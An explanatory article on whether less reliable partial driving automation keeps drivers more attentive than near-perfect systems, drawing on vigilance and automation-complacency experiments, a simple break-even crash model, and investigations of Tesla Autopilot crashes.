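# Does an imperfect driving system keep drivers more attentive than a near-perfect one?

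## The question, its terms, and when a less reliable system would be safer

Many new cars can hold their lane and keep their distance from the car ahead without help from the person in the driver's seat. That person is still the driver, and while the system is on, they must watch the road and how the car handles it, and take over at once if the car does something wrong or fails to do something necessary. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Driver readiness and intervention management* (2025), a technical specification for such systems, this duty holds whether or not the car gives an alert.

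Engineers call this partial automation, or Level 2. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering association SAE International, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could). At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while it is on, and the driver spots hazards, responds to them and supervises the system. At Level 3, the system takes on the whole driving task, and the person may stop supervising but must respond when the system requests a takeover.

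A car's automation level depends on the role its manufacturer gives the driver, not on how well the car drives. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, a guide to supervised automation, Phil Koopman points out that an advanced Level 2 car might be indistinguishable in practice from a robotaxi and still be Level 2, because its maker holds a human responsible. So the same label and the same duty to watch can apply to a car that needs help every few miles and to one that hardly ever does.

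People get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Scientific American's *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot’s Limits* recounts that NASA researchers found more foolproof automation harder to monitor in highly automated cockpits. Drivers might therefore stay alert in a car that errs often but stop watching in one that is nearly perfect. MIT researchers suggested something similar in 2019, when they reported in *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* that the drivers they studied had stayed alert. ISO also says that vigilance may decline with a system that keeps its lane reliably and stay high with one that often needs the driver to step in.

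Whether the error-prone car would also be safer depends on how fast drivers' attention falls as errors become rarer. Simple arithmetic shows how fast it would have to fall for the error-prone car to be the safer one.

### Failures, misses and trust

For the arithmetic, failure is defined broadly as any event in which the system would cause a danger, or not avoid one, unless the driver acted. SAE International uses "system failure" more narrowly, for a malfunction that stops the system from doing its part of the driving, and excludes momentary lapses that come from the limits of a Level 2 system's design. A broken camera counts under both definitions, but a car that is working as designed and heads for the barrier at an exit ramp because its software misreads the lane markings counts only under the broad one. The driver has to intervene in both cases, so the broad definition is the one that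 matters for supervision. The failure rate is the number of failures per mile driven with the system on, and a more reliable system has a lower rate.

Some failures trigger a warning. In one of SAE International's examples, a camera fault stops a steering feature from detecting lane markings, and the feature displays a message and switches itself off. A silent failure is one that the system neither detects nor announces, so the driver can notice it only by watching the road and the car's behaviour. Sometimes that is enough, as when the car drifts visibly across a line, but sometimes there is nothing to notice until an obstacle is close.

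The miss probability is the chance that the driver does not correct a failure in time. Complacency, which means checking the automation less than its actual failure rate warrants, raises this probability. By this definition, a driver who checks a better system less often than a worse one is not necessarily complacent, because the better system needs less checking. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, reports that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. In a car, the competing task may well be using a phone.

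Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do in the situation at hand. The situation matters because drivers seem to learn what a system can do one situation at a time. Koopman expects a driver whose car has stopped for the first 50 or 100 red lights to become complacent about red lights, and a driver whose car struggles where exit ramps split off to stay ready there.

Drivers also need calibrated trust to decide when to use the system, a decision that SAE International assigns to the driver at Level 2. Every such system has an operational design domain, the roads and conditions its engineers designed it for, such as controlled-access highways in fair weather. Unlike a Level 3 system, a Level 2 system doesn't have to keep itself within its domain, so a driver can leave it on in fog or on a country road, where it may fail far more often. A driver who understands the domain can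 therefore lower the failure rate by using the system only within it, without having to watch more closely.

### Looking, understanding and acting

People often call drivers "attentive" without distinguishing between looking at the road, understanding what is happening there, and acting in time. Experiments have shown that drivers can do some of these without the others.

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) reports three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers had to supervise a highly reliable system. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed a car or a bag in the way. Some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) crashed with their eyes on the object. ISO's account adds that they had their hands on the wheel and explained afterwards that they had trusted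 the car to avoid the collision. They could see the object but did not understand that the car would not respond to it.

A driving-simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, found a similar gap. Drivers first looked at hazards at about the same time whether they were driving themselves or supervising a Level 2 system with their hands off the wheel. The one significant difference in when they looked may have been due to chance, according to the paper. But they made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later under automation, which left less time before a collision.

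Even a driver who understands the scene needs time to act. ISO puts the usual response to a takeover request at 1 to 3 seconds, but warns that this covers only the time until the driver grabs the wheel or touches the brake, which may be well before they have the car under stable control. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 30 to 95 metres in that time. In a silent failure, the system makes no request, so the driver must first notice that something is wrong. Koopman thinks that people who have mentally tuned out can need tens of seconds to regain their grasp of the situation.

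A camera that tracks a driver's gaze therefore measures only part of what determines whether the driver catches a failure. The miss probability depends on whether the driver looks, understands and acts, which makes it the right quantity for comparing systems but also hard to observe.

### The break-even condition

For a crash of the relevant kind to happen, the system must fail and the driver must miss the failure. If every missed failure ends in a crash, then

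c = f × m

where c is crashes per mile, f the failure rate and m the miss probability. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, use this product for test cars with a human supervisor on board, and suggest a similar analysis for highly capable cars that the public drives. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) gives the idea a general form, in which expected loss equals the probability of a failure, times the probability of harm once a failure has happened, times the average severity of the harm.

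The value of m probably depends on f. Koopman and Osyk argue that supervision becomes harder as the automation matures, and that human ability varies nonlinearly with the failure rate. If m were constant, halving the failures would halve the crashes, and the more reliable system would always be safer.

A simple model of this dependence makes m proportional to f^(−k), where k measures how fast supervision decays as failures become rarer. If failures become ten times rarer, the share the driver misses is multiplied by 10^k. With k = 0 attention does not change, with k = 0.3 the missed share doubles, and with k = 1 it grows tenfold. Putting this into the formula makes c proportional to f × f^(−k), or f^(1−k).

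Whether a more reliable system crashes less often depends on k. If k is below 1, crashes fall as failures fall, because the driver's attention decays more slowly than the system improves. If k is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and crashes stay level. A more reliable system crashes more often than a less reliable one only if k is above 1.

A driver cannot miss more than all of the failures, so m cannot rise above 1. Once it reaches 1, c equals f, and every further improvement in reliability lowers the crash rate again. If there is a danger zone, it is therefore in the middle, among systems reliable enough that drivers stop paying attention but not reliable enough to be safe without their attention.

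The following example uses assumed numbers, not data from a real car, to illustrate the size of these effects. Suppose a system fails once every 10 miles and its driver misses 1 failure in 100,000, which gives one crash per million miles. For comparison, RAND, an American research organisation, counted 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on US roads in 2013. The table shows the system as it improves, once with k = 1.2 and once with k = 0.8.

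| One failure every | Failures missed, k = 1.2 | Crashes per million miles, k = 1.2 | Failures missed, k = 0.8 | Crashes per million miles, k = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 miles | 0.001% | 1 | 0.001% | 1 |
| 1,000 miles | 0.25% | 2.5 | 0.04% | 0.4 |
| 100,000 miles | 63% | 6.3 | 1.6% | 0.16 |
| 10 million miles | 100% | 0.1 | 63% | 0.06 |

With k = 1.2, making failures 100 times rarer raises crashes to about two and a half times the starting rate, and making them 10,000 times rarer raises crashes to more than six times that rate. Crashes peak at 6.8 per million miles, when the system fails once in roughly 147,000 miles and the driver has just stopped catching any failures. The crash rate returns to its starting level only when the system fails once in a million miles. With k = 0.8, the driver's attention also declines, from missing almost no failures to missing most of them, but every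 improvement in reliability still reduces crashes.

Nearly everyone who has studied the question expects drivers of better systems to miss a larger share of failures, and they do in both halves of the table. But this makes the imperfect system safer only if the missed share grows by a larger factor than the failure rate shrinks. If failures become ten times rarer and drivers miss twice the share of them, crashes still fall by four fifths.

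The ceiling on m gives a second test, which needs no assumption about k. If one system fails R times as often as another, it can be the safer of the two only if its drivers miss fewer than 1 in R of its failures, since even a driver who misses every failure in the better car has only 1/R as many to miss. A hypothetical example from Koopman shows how demanding this is. He argues that if a car stops at only half of all stop signs, its driver will be ready to brake at every one, whereas a driver whose car has stopped at 999 signs in a row will be unprepared when it fails at the thousandth. Both claims are plausible, but the worse car fails 500 times as often. Over 1,000 signs, the better car runs one if its driver is never ready. The worse car fails to stop at 500. If its driver misses 1 in 1,000 of those failures, it runs half a sign on average and is the safer car. If the driver misses 1 in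 100, it runs five, and the better system is safer despite its inattentive driver.

The same check applies to the test-track result. If drivers already miss 28 per cent of one kind of failure, that share can grow by a factor of at most about 3.6, to 100 per cent. Making that kind of failure four times rarer must then reduce crashes, however careless drivers become. The argument for an imperfect system works only if drivers start out catching almost every failure. This is difficult to establish because an experiment with 76 people, though large enough to measure a miss probability of 28 per cent, cannot distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000.

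### Why more attention can come with more crashes

The formula is a simplification, and some of what it leaves out works against the less reliable car.

Some failures happen faster than an ordinary driver can compensate for. Koopman's examples are abrupt swerves, dramatic acceleration and unexpected braking, which he would class as design defects and not blame on the supervisor. Attention doesn't help with these failures, so the number of crashes they cause depends only on the failure rate. Suppose that 1 failure in 10,000 is of this sort, and use the k = 1.2 columns of the table again. The car that fails every 10 miles now has 10 additional crashes per million miles, for a total of 11. The car that fails every 1,000 miles has 0.1 additional crashes, for a total of 2.6. The first car's driver is much more attentive but crashes about four times as often. Greater attention therefore doesn't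 guarantee greater safety, even where attention decays fast enough to make k exceed 1. On these numbers, one uncorrectable failure in about 65,000 is enough to cancel the less reliable car's advantage over the car with 100 times fewer failures.

The formula also treats all failures alike, but a real system has many kinds, which differ in how often they occur and how likely the driver is to miss them. If drivers learn a system piece by piece, as Koopman expects, a car that wobbles visibly in every bend may keep its driver alert to bends and little else. The same car might, very rarely and without warning, fail to brake for a stationary vehicle. Its overall failure rate would be high, but the wobbling would not have prepared the driver for the deadly failure. Frequent failures protect people only if the alertness they produce carries over to the rare, dangerous ones.

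The clarity of a system's limits matters, as well as how often the driver runs into them. Koopman argues that a car that stops itself at most traffic lights, but not quite all, may be more dangerous than one that stops itself at none. Every driver of the simpler car knows who is responsible for the lights. A count of failures does not capture that difference. Nor does a count of crashes measure their severity, so a system whose errors mostly happen in car parks could have the higher c and still do less harm.

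Other road users complicate any comparison. Some crashes would happen whatever the system or its driver did, as when someone runs into the back of a car waiting at a red light. If these crashes add one per million miles to each system's crash rate, rates of 1 and 2.5 become 2 and 3.5, and the difference is harder to detect in crash statistics. Other drivers also affect the failure rate, because the same system will encounter more situations it cannot handle in dense city traffic than on an empty highway. Two systems' failure rates can be compared only if people use the systems on similar roads.

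Crash records would answer the question most directly, but so far they have been little help. ISO noted in 2025 that studies of crash records and insurance data had found no effect of Level 2 use on road safety, positive or negative. Most of the research instead measures where drivers look, how soon they brake, and how many of them miss a failure staged by an experimenter. These measurements are evidence about m. Estimating c from them also requires a failure rate and some reason to think that the staged failure resembles the ones the car produces on the road.

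## Laboratory experiments on monitoring automation, 1948 to 2014

During the Second World War, radar operators on British anti-submarine aircraft missed echoes on their screens, and the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a person could keep watch effectively. Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, devised a laboratory version of the job, the clock test, and published the results in 1948 in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*. A pointer moved round a blank dial in small steps, one per second. Twelve times in each half-hour of a two-hour session, it took a double step, and the observer had to press a key. Observers missed about 15 per cent of the double steps in the first half-hour and a little over a quarter in each later one.

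The clock test became the standard demonstration of the vigilance decrement. It is weaker evidence about the effect of reliability, because the double steps came equally often throughout and only the time on watch changed. The important question for partial automation is how the probability of missing a failure changes with the failure rate. People tend to miss a larger share of signals when signals are rarer, which psychologists call the signal-rate effect. Similarly, the imperfection hypothesis is that frequent, visible failures keep people who supervise a machine attentive because they expect more failures.

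In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, pointed out that designers automate a process because they think people do it badly, then ask a person to check that the automation is doing it well. She cited Mackworth's work as evidence that even a motivated person cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. The person who has to take over will also be out of practice, just when unusual conditions call for the most skill. An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so nothing looks wrong until the controller reaches its limit.

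Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may require the largest investment in training that person. But she did not measure how quickly supervision worsens as a system improves, and the case for an imperfect system depends on that rate.

### Steady and varying failures in a flight simulation

On this point, later researchers most often cite *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), in which 40 people supervised an imperfect automatic system in two experiments. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described in detail what appears to be the first experiment, with 24 adults aged 19 to 43.

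Participants did three tasks at once on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a target in the centre of a window, pumped fuel between tanks to hold the main tanks at a set level, and supervised software that monitored four engine gauges. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, the pointer on one of the gauges moved away from its normal position. Usually the software detected this, turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the software failed, it gave no warning and a green "OK" light stayed on, which made the failure harder to suspect. The participant then had to notice the pointer and press a key. After ten seconds the fault disappeared whether or not the participant had responded.

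The researchers told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel because the software would handle the gauges. They also said that the software was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed.

Each participant completed twelve ten-minute blocks over four sessions. For half of the participants, the software's reliability stayed the same from block to block. For six of them, it caught 14 of the 16 faults in each block (87.5 per cent) and missed 2. For the other six, it caught only 9 (56.25 per cent) and missed 7. For the remaining twelve participants, the software switched between these two levels every block. In the last two blocks, the researchers shut the software off without warning to simulate a complete breakdown.

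Detection rates in the constant-reliability and varying-reliability groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but did in each of the other eleven. The varying group's rate rose above 80 per cent after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. The constant group improved when the software shut down, but still did not reach the varying group's level. In the second experiment, the gauges were the only task, and people caught failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied.

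Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the advantage of varying reliability from the work of the psychologist Ellen Langer. She had argued that people form an idea of a device when they first encounter it and stop revising that idea if the device keeps behaving the same way. Software whose reliability changes every ten minutes prevents them from settling on one idea.

However, the relevant test of the imperfection hypothesis is the comparison between the two groups whose software never changed. If frequent failures keep people attentive, the group that faced 7 failures every ten minutes should have caught a larger share of them than the group that faced 2. The researchers were somewhat surprised to find no significant difference. They concluded that the varying group's advantage did not come from seeing more failures. The consistently poor software had failed more often than the varying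 software did on average, but it had not produced the same benefit.

People with the poor software left 3.5 times as many faults uncorrected, because it failed 3.5 times as often and they had the same probability of missing each failure (c = f × m). If both groups had caught a third of the failures, for example, they would have left about 4.7 faults uncorrected every ten minutes with the poor software and 1.3 with the good.

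The software with a varying failure rate may well have left fewer failures uncorrected than the steadily good software, even though it failed more than twice as often. It averaged 4.5 failures per ten minutes, so at a detection rate of 80 per cent about 0.9 went uncorrected. The steadily good software produced only 2 in the same time, but its users would have left more than 0.9 uncorrected if they missed more than 45 per cent. They probably did, since their detection rate was low. The benefit came from the changing failure rate, so a designer could not get it simply by building a less reliable machine.

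### Did frequent failures help, or only variation?

With only six people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between the two constant conditions. In 2004, Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto repeated it as closely as they could, again with 24 people, and added an eye tracker. This time the people with steadily good software caught a smaller share of failures than any other group, including the one with steadily poor software. So in the replication, frequent failures helped people catch a larger share of them, even when the failure rate never changed.

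Bagheri and Jamieson also compared participants during blocks in which everyone's software was good and left only 2 failures for them to catch. Participants whose software had bad stretches in other blocks caught significantly more of these failures than participants whose software was always good. This is the best evidence in this group of studies for the imperfection hypothesis, because it suggests that alertness from a bad stretch lasts into a good one. In blocks with poor software, people whose software was steadily poor did not differ significantly from people whose software varied, although the steadily poor group did worse in 11 of the 12 blocks.

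The level of reliability mattered in other experiments, as it did in the replication. May and colleagues reported in 1993 that people caught more failures when reliability was lower, though still fewer than when they did all the monitoring by hand. Singh, Tiwari and Singh tested 120 non-pilots with software of low, moderate or high reliability, after either 30 or 60 minutes of training, and found that constant high reliability increased complacency. Together, the experiments suggest that people miss a larger share of failures when a system fails rarely and at a steady rate, and that the original study was too small to show this.

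The replication still does not show that frequent failures reduced the number of faults left uncorrected. People had 2 faults to catch every ten minutes with the steadily good software and 7 with the steadily poor software. Even if the first group had missed every fault, the second group would have had to catch more than 71 per cent of theirs to leave fewer uncorrected.

Participants in the earlier experiments might also have missed failures because the gauges were at the edge of the screen, away from the manual tasks. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, moved the gauges to the centre for 12 non-pilots. According to the 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, participants whose automation had constant reliability still monitored it poorly. Having the gauges in front of them was evidently not enough, much as drivers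 in the test-track experiments crashed while looking at the obstacle.

A learning process may be enough to produce the pattern. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, from 2000, reproduces the effect of varying reliability in a simulated network whose connections change with experience. If people learn in a similar way, long periods in which the machine does the work would gradually weaken their tendency to respond, even if they never decided to trust it.

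### Single failures and very high reliability

Even the more reliable software in these experiments failed every five minutes. Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman tested a much rarer failure in 1996, in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*. Their automation failed once in half an hour, either in the first ten minutes or in the last ten. People were more likely to miss the failure if they had other tasks to do while monitoring. On the complex monitoring task, they also missed it more often when it came late, so the vigilance decrement appears even with only one signal to detect.

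The better system failed once in half an hour, compared with six times for the 87.5 per cent software. People could therefore leave more failures uncorrected with the better system only if they missed more than six times the share they missed with the 87.5 per cent software. That is impossible if they already missed more than 17 per cent with the 87.5 per cent software, because six times that share is more than 100 per cent.

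*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reports two studies in which participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. The studies also tested whether participants noticed a single failure over three sessions. Monitoring worsened as reliability rose and as participants gained experience with the system, and realistic levels of reliability impaired it severely. Participants trusted the more reliable systems more. Demanding displays also worsened monitoring, and *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004) lists the complexity of the monitoring task among the most important influences on monitoring.

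The finding about experience is more worrying for cars. A laboratory participant uses a system for a few hours, whereas an owner may use it for hundreds of hours over several years. The finding suggests that early assessments of a driver's attention will be too favourable.

The direction of the reliability effect supports the imperfection hypothesis, but the total number of missed failures depends on the size of the effect. If a system improves from 87.5 to 99 per cent reliability, failures become 12.5 times rarer, so the number missed can rise only if people were missing less than 8 per cent of failures before. Participants who did several tasks at once rarely came close to that rate. Even the most successful group in the 1992 report missed nearly 20 per cent of failures for much of the experiment.

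The same limit applies to a later experiment in which 96 people watched several automated displays at once. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) set the displays to 70, 85 and 95 per cent reliability. If the displays handled equally many events, the 70 per cent display made six times as many errors as the 95 per cent display. Even if people missed every error on the 95 per cent display, the 70 per cent display would leave fewer errors uncorrected only if they missed less than a sixth of its errors.

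Foroughi and colleagues also found that participants failed to notice the automation's misses, where it overlooked something, about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, where it reported something that was not there. False alarms are easier to notice because they draw attention to themselves. If a car's visible mistakes are mostly needless braking but its dangerous ones are obstacles it never detects, its driver will get much more practice at noticing false alarms than misses.

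### When rare checking is the right strategy

Singh and colleagues, in their study of 120 people, define complacency as an inability to detect an automation malfunction. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki had objected to this way of reasoning in 2000, in *Attention and Complacency*. Someone with several things to watch will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs, even if they divide their attention in the best possible way, and it may be right to check a reliable device rarely. A missed failure therefore does not prove complacency. To prove it, a researcher would have to work out how often the person should have checked and show that they checked less. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on accident investigation, quotes Moray and Inagaki's complaint that calling an operator complacent blames them for failing to detect signals.

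A small calculation shows how far this objection reaches. Suppose that a person glances at the gauges at random moments, r times per second on average, and that each failure stays visible for w seconds. The probability that no glance falls within those seconds is e^(−rw), so this is the miss probability m. Let every glance cost g, because it takes attention from other tasks, and every missed failure cost L. With f failures per second, the total cost per second is

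g × r + f × L × e^(−rw)

The cost is lowest when one more glance would cost exactly as much as it saves, which happens when m = g / (f × L × w). Multiplying by f gives the rate of uncorrected failures:

f × m = g / (L × w)

A person who checks in the best possible way leaves the same number of failures uncorrected however often the machine fails. As the machine improves, the person checks less and gives more attention to other things. In the break-even condition, this means k is exactly 1. The result holds until failures are so rare that glancing is no longer worth the effort, and the person misses all of them.

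In the flight simulation, failures stayed visible for ten seconds. If missing one failure were as bad as having to make 100 glances, the best strategy would be to glance about every 4 seconds with the poor software, missing 9 per cent of failures, and about every 8 seconds with the good software, missing 30 per cent. Two people following these strategies would each leave 0.6 faults uncorrected every ten minutes, and neither would be complacent, because both would be checking as often as they should.

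So even a large rise in the miss rate can be harmless and sensible. The less reliable machine is safer only if people supervising the more reliable one fall further short of the best monitoring strategy than people supervising the less reliable one. Researchers who say that reliability breeds complacency should mean this larger shortfall.

Bagheri and Jamieson used an eye tracker to look for signs of complacency. People with the steadily good software went longer between looks at the gauges than the other groups did, and across all participants, those who looked less often caught fewer failures (a correlation of −0.57). Both findings are consistent with complacency. But the time between looks in the group with steadily good software grew only during the first three blocks and then shrank towards that of the other groups, while the group's detection of failures stayed poor. They concluded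 that the changes in attention over time did not support complacency as the explanation.

Their conclusion is less certain than it sounds, because the groups did not differ significantly in how their looking changed over time. If the pattern is real, people with reliable software eventually looked about as often as the others but still caught fewer failures, which would mean that they missed failures partly because they noticed less when they looked. The trust ratings were inconclusive. People who trusted the software more caught fewer failures, but trust did not differ significantly between the reliability groups, and the test had only a 30 per cent chance of detecting the difference in question.

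*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* supplies the standard that Moray and Inagaki had asked for. It assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in the flight simulation and finds that the best checking strategy is the same whatever the software's reliability. People with steadily reliable software monitored in a way that carried a higher penalty than the best strategy. In the glancing calculation above, better software calls for less checking because the penalties for glances and misses are different from those in this model. Whether rare checking counts as complacency therefore depends on the penalty for a missed failure relative to that for a glance, and nobody really knows what those penalties should be in a simulation.

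### How reliable an aid must be to help at all

The experiments described so far compare better and worse automation, but Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon asked in 2007 when automation is worse than having none. In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, they combined results from 20 studies of aids that diagnose a situation for a person, such as alarms, and related people's performance to the aid's reliability. When reliability was below about 70 per cent, with an uncertainty of some 14 percentage points either way, people did worse with the aid than without it, presumably because they kept relying on advice they should have ignored.

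The studies measured how well the person and the aid did together. Imperfect aids were often useful, and the joint result generally improved as the aid became more reliable, even though people may have checked it less. But these aids erred far more often than a car's lane keeping does, so the finding does not rule out a dangerous range at much higher reliability. The 70 per cent figure, which is the share of judgements an aid gets right, cannot serve as a threshold for cars, because a car that judged only 70 per cent of bends correctly would be useless.

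In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues studied how much of the job automation does, rather than how well it works. Their meta-analysis, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, statistically combines the results of 18 earlier experiments. With more of the job automated, people did better and had less work as long as everything functioned. When the automation failed, they did worse, and they had a poorer grasp of the situation. These losses were most likely once automation went beyond analysing information and chose actions.

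A Level 2 car, which steers and brakes, is well past that boundary. The meta-analysis therefore gives reason to expect a driver with Level 2 automation to recover more slowly than one who only gets lane-departure warnings. It is not evidence that a driver of a good Level 2 car recovers worse than a driver of a bad one, because both cars do the same part of the job. People often confuse the two comparisons, as if making a lane-keeping system more accurate gave it more to do.

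### From the screen to the road

Failures in the laboratory were extremely frequent by the standards of driving. At 60 miles per hour, the good software in the flight simulation would have failed once every 5 miles and the poor software once every 1.4 miles. If the two constant groups in the 1992 report had the same miss probability, k was about 0 over that range, but it might be quite different between one failure in 1,000 miles and one in 100,000. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could limit performance after a total breakdown even if the software had been 99 to 100 per cent reliable, but they tested no software above 87.5 per cent.

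Missing a failure only lowered a participant's score, whereas a driver who misses one may die. In the glancing calculation, making a miss a thousand times worse makes the lowest achievable probability of a miss a thousand times smaller. Drivers may therefore catch a much larger share of failures than people at a screen, at least while they believe that failures can happen. But this only partly favors reliable systems, because drivers who start out catching nearly every failure also have much more room to get worse than people at a screen.

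The effect of reliability on detection disappeared when monitoring the gauges was the only task, so the effect depends on how much else a driver is doing. The experimenter set the participants' workload, but drivers choose their own and may take on more as they come to trust the car. An experiment with fixed tasks doesn't capture this response to reliability, which could make k larger on the road.

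Feedback also differs between the laboratory and the road. In the replication, a failure that the participant missed disappeared after ten seconds, and the participant never learned of it. Someone could miss most failures and still think the software was excellent. Drivers usually notice when a car drifts out of its lane, so they should learn more from each failure they experience. But they learn nothing from a failure that happens to have no consequences, such as when the car has just left a lane containing an obstacle it would not have detected.

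In the varying condition, the software's reliability changed for no reason participants could see, so they had to stay alert all the time. A car's reliability also varies, but often with conditions the driver can see, such as rain, roadworks or the end of a motorway. If drivers learn a system one situation at a time, as Koopman expects, variation may not keep them alert for a rare failure on a clear, straight road as it did participants in the laboratory. Drivers can also switch the system off where it does badly, which no participant in these experiments could do.

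## The first partly automated cars, 2013 to 2020: crashes and controlled experiments

Drivers on the road can choose what else to do while the machine works, unlike participants in the laboratory experiments. In 2012, before Tesla released Autopilot, Google let employee volunteers use its automated Lexus cars on the freeway part of their commute, according to Fortune (2015). They had to promise to keep paying attention. "The cars performed flawlessly. The people did not," Astro Teller, the head of Google's research division X, said in a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in Afflictor's *The Cars Performed Flawlessly. The People Did Not*. Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, recalls that one volunteer turned round at 65 miles per hour to search the back seat for his laptop because he wanted to charge his phone (Waymo, 2016).

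Google had planned to sell a highway driving system that would sound an alert when the driver had to take over. John Krafcik, Waymo's chief executive, later said in Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* that Google dropped the plan after watching films of employees in tests from 2013. People who had stopped following the traffic found it hard to take over, so Google decided the system was unsafe and turned to cars that need no driver.

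Waymo's explanation is that people trust a technology very quickly once they see it work. The trial fits that explanation but doesn't test it, because no comparison group commuted in a less reliable car. The cars also didn't fail, so the trial couldn't show what share of failures the employees would have missed. Google's decision still made sense. If drivers of a good system catch almost none of its failures, the number of crashes depends almost entirely on how often it fails, and the way to reduce crashes is to improve the car until it doesn't need a driver.

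### Williston and Mountain View

Tesla instead sold a system that drivers had to supervise. On 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown died near Williston, Florida, when his Model S, with Autopilot on, hit the trailer of a lorry crossing the road. Tesla said that Autopilot could not detect the trailer's white side against a bright sky, so this was a silent failure. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in 2017 that the lorry driver had failed to give way and that Brown had not reacted because he relied too much on the automation. It also criticised Autopilot's design for letting him stop paying attention for long periods.

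Within days of Tesla disclosing the crash, the urban planner Antonio Loro connected it with the laboratory research in Undark's *The Real Flaw in Tesla's Autopilot*. He cited an experiment in which people were more likely to notice a failure early in a flight simulation than late, and argued that Autopilot's successes lull drivers in the same way. A month before Brown died, he posted a video in which he credited Autopilot with saving him from a collision with a truck and remarked that he had not been watching that side. If he learned anything from the incident, it was probably that the car would notice what he missed.

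The Mountain View crash is harder to explain by a lack of visible failures. On 23 March 2018, a Model X on Autopilot left its lane where an exit ramp splits off a California highway, and hit a damaged crash cushion in front of a concrete barrier. The driver, a 38-year-old software engineer at Apple, died. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data. Autopilot began steering left 5.9 seconds before the impact. Two seconds later, it no longer detected a car ahead and sped up towards the 75 miles per hour the driver had set. It gave no collision warning, and neither Autopilot nor the driver braked.

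A game was open on his phone. Investigators could not tell whether he was holding the phone, but they concluded that the game had probably distracted him and that he relied too much on Autopilot. They attributed the steering error to limits in the software that interpreted the camera images. For someone playing a game, 5.9 seconds is very little time. Arkansas Online (2017) describes Stanford research in which most drivers playing a smartphone game needed more than five seconds to regain control when they abruptly had to return to driving, even though they knew they had to take over.

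The Mountain View driver did not correct Autopilot's steering error on the day of the crash, but he had seen it before. His family and a friend told investigators that Autopilot had often steered towards the barrier at this spot. In 15 days of data from his morning commutes, the NTSB found two such incidents, apparently in the same place, on 27 February and 19 March. Both times his hands were on the wheel and he steered back within two seconds. After the second, four days before the crash, he texted a friend that Autopilot had almost made him hit the median again. He had the game open during that morning's commute too, as he did every working day that week.

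So a driver could still miss a frightening failure after experiencing it several times, remembering where it happened and talking about it. One case can't refute a claim about drivers in general, and the NTSB investigates the failures that drivers miss, not the many they correct. But this case does show how reliably a driver of such a car has to catch its failures. At two swerves in 15 commutes, a driver would face about 31 in a year of 230 commutes. A driver who caught 99 per cent of them would still crash about once every three years.

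Tesla had also tried to make drivers expect trouble through written warnings. Before using Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, drivers had to accept a message in which Tesla explained that it called the feature a "Beta" version "to encourage a higher level of vigilance". The owner's manual contained more than 50 warnings about the limits of Autopilot's features. Tesla told drivers not to use Autosteer where lane markings were faded, but the car let them do so. One of the lines at the Mountain View exit was faded. After the Williston crash, the NTSB had recommended that Tesla restrict Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for and find a better way to sense whether the driver was engaged. In 2020, the NTSB classed Tesla's response to both recommendations as unacceptable.

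### Test drives with one level of reliability

Crash investigators reason backwards from a failure the driver missed, whereas experimenters can stage the same failure for every driver and count how many miss it. Trent Victor and colleagues did this in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, the test-track study in which 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking at the obstacle.

Reminders to supervise kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel but did not prevent the crashes. Victor and colleagues call the cause an expectation mismatch, meaning that the driver sees the obstacle but wrongly expects the car to deal with it. That expectation had been correct for half an hour. The Mountain View driver, by contrast, was probably looking at his phone. A system that checks whether drivers are watching the road could have caught his inattention, but it would not have flagged the drivers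 on the test track.

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton tested how well people monitor an automated car over time. Participants sat in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watched the road for hazards. As the drive went on, they detected a much smaller share of the hazards and reacted more slowly to those they did detect. They also rated the task as demanding and stressful. This is the same vigilance decrement that Mackworth had found with his clock. It occurred even though monitoring was the participants' only job. In the flight simulation, by contrast, people with nothing else to do had caught failures very efficiently.

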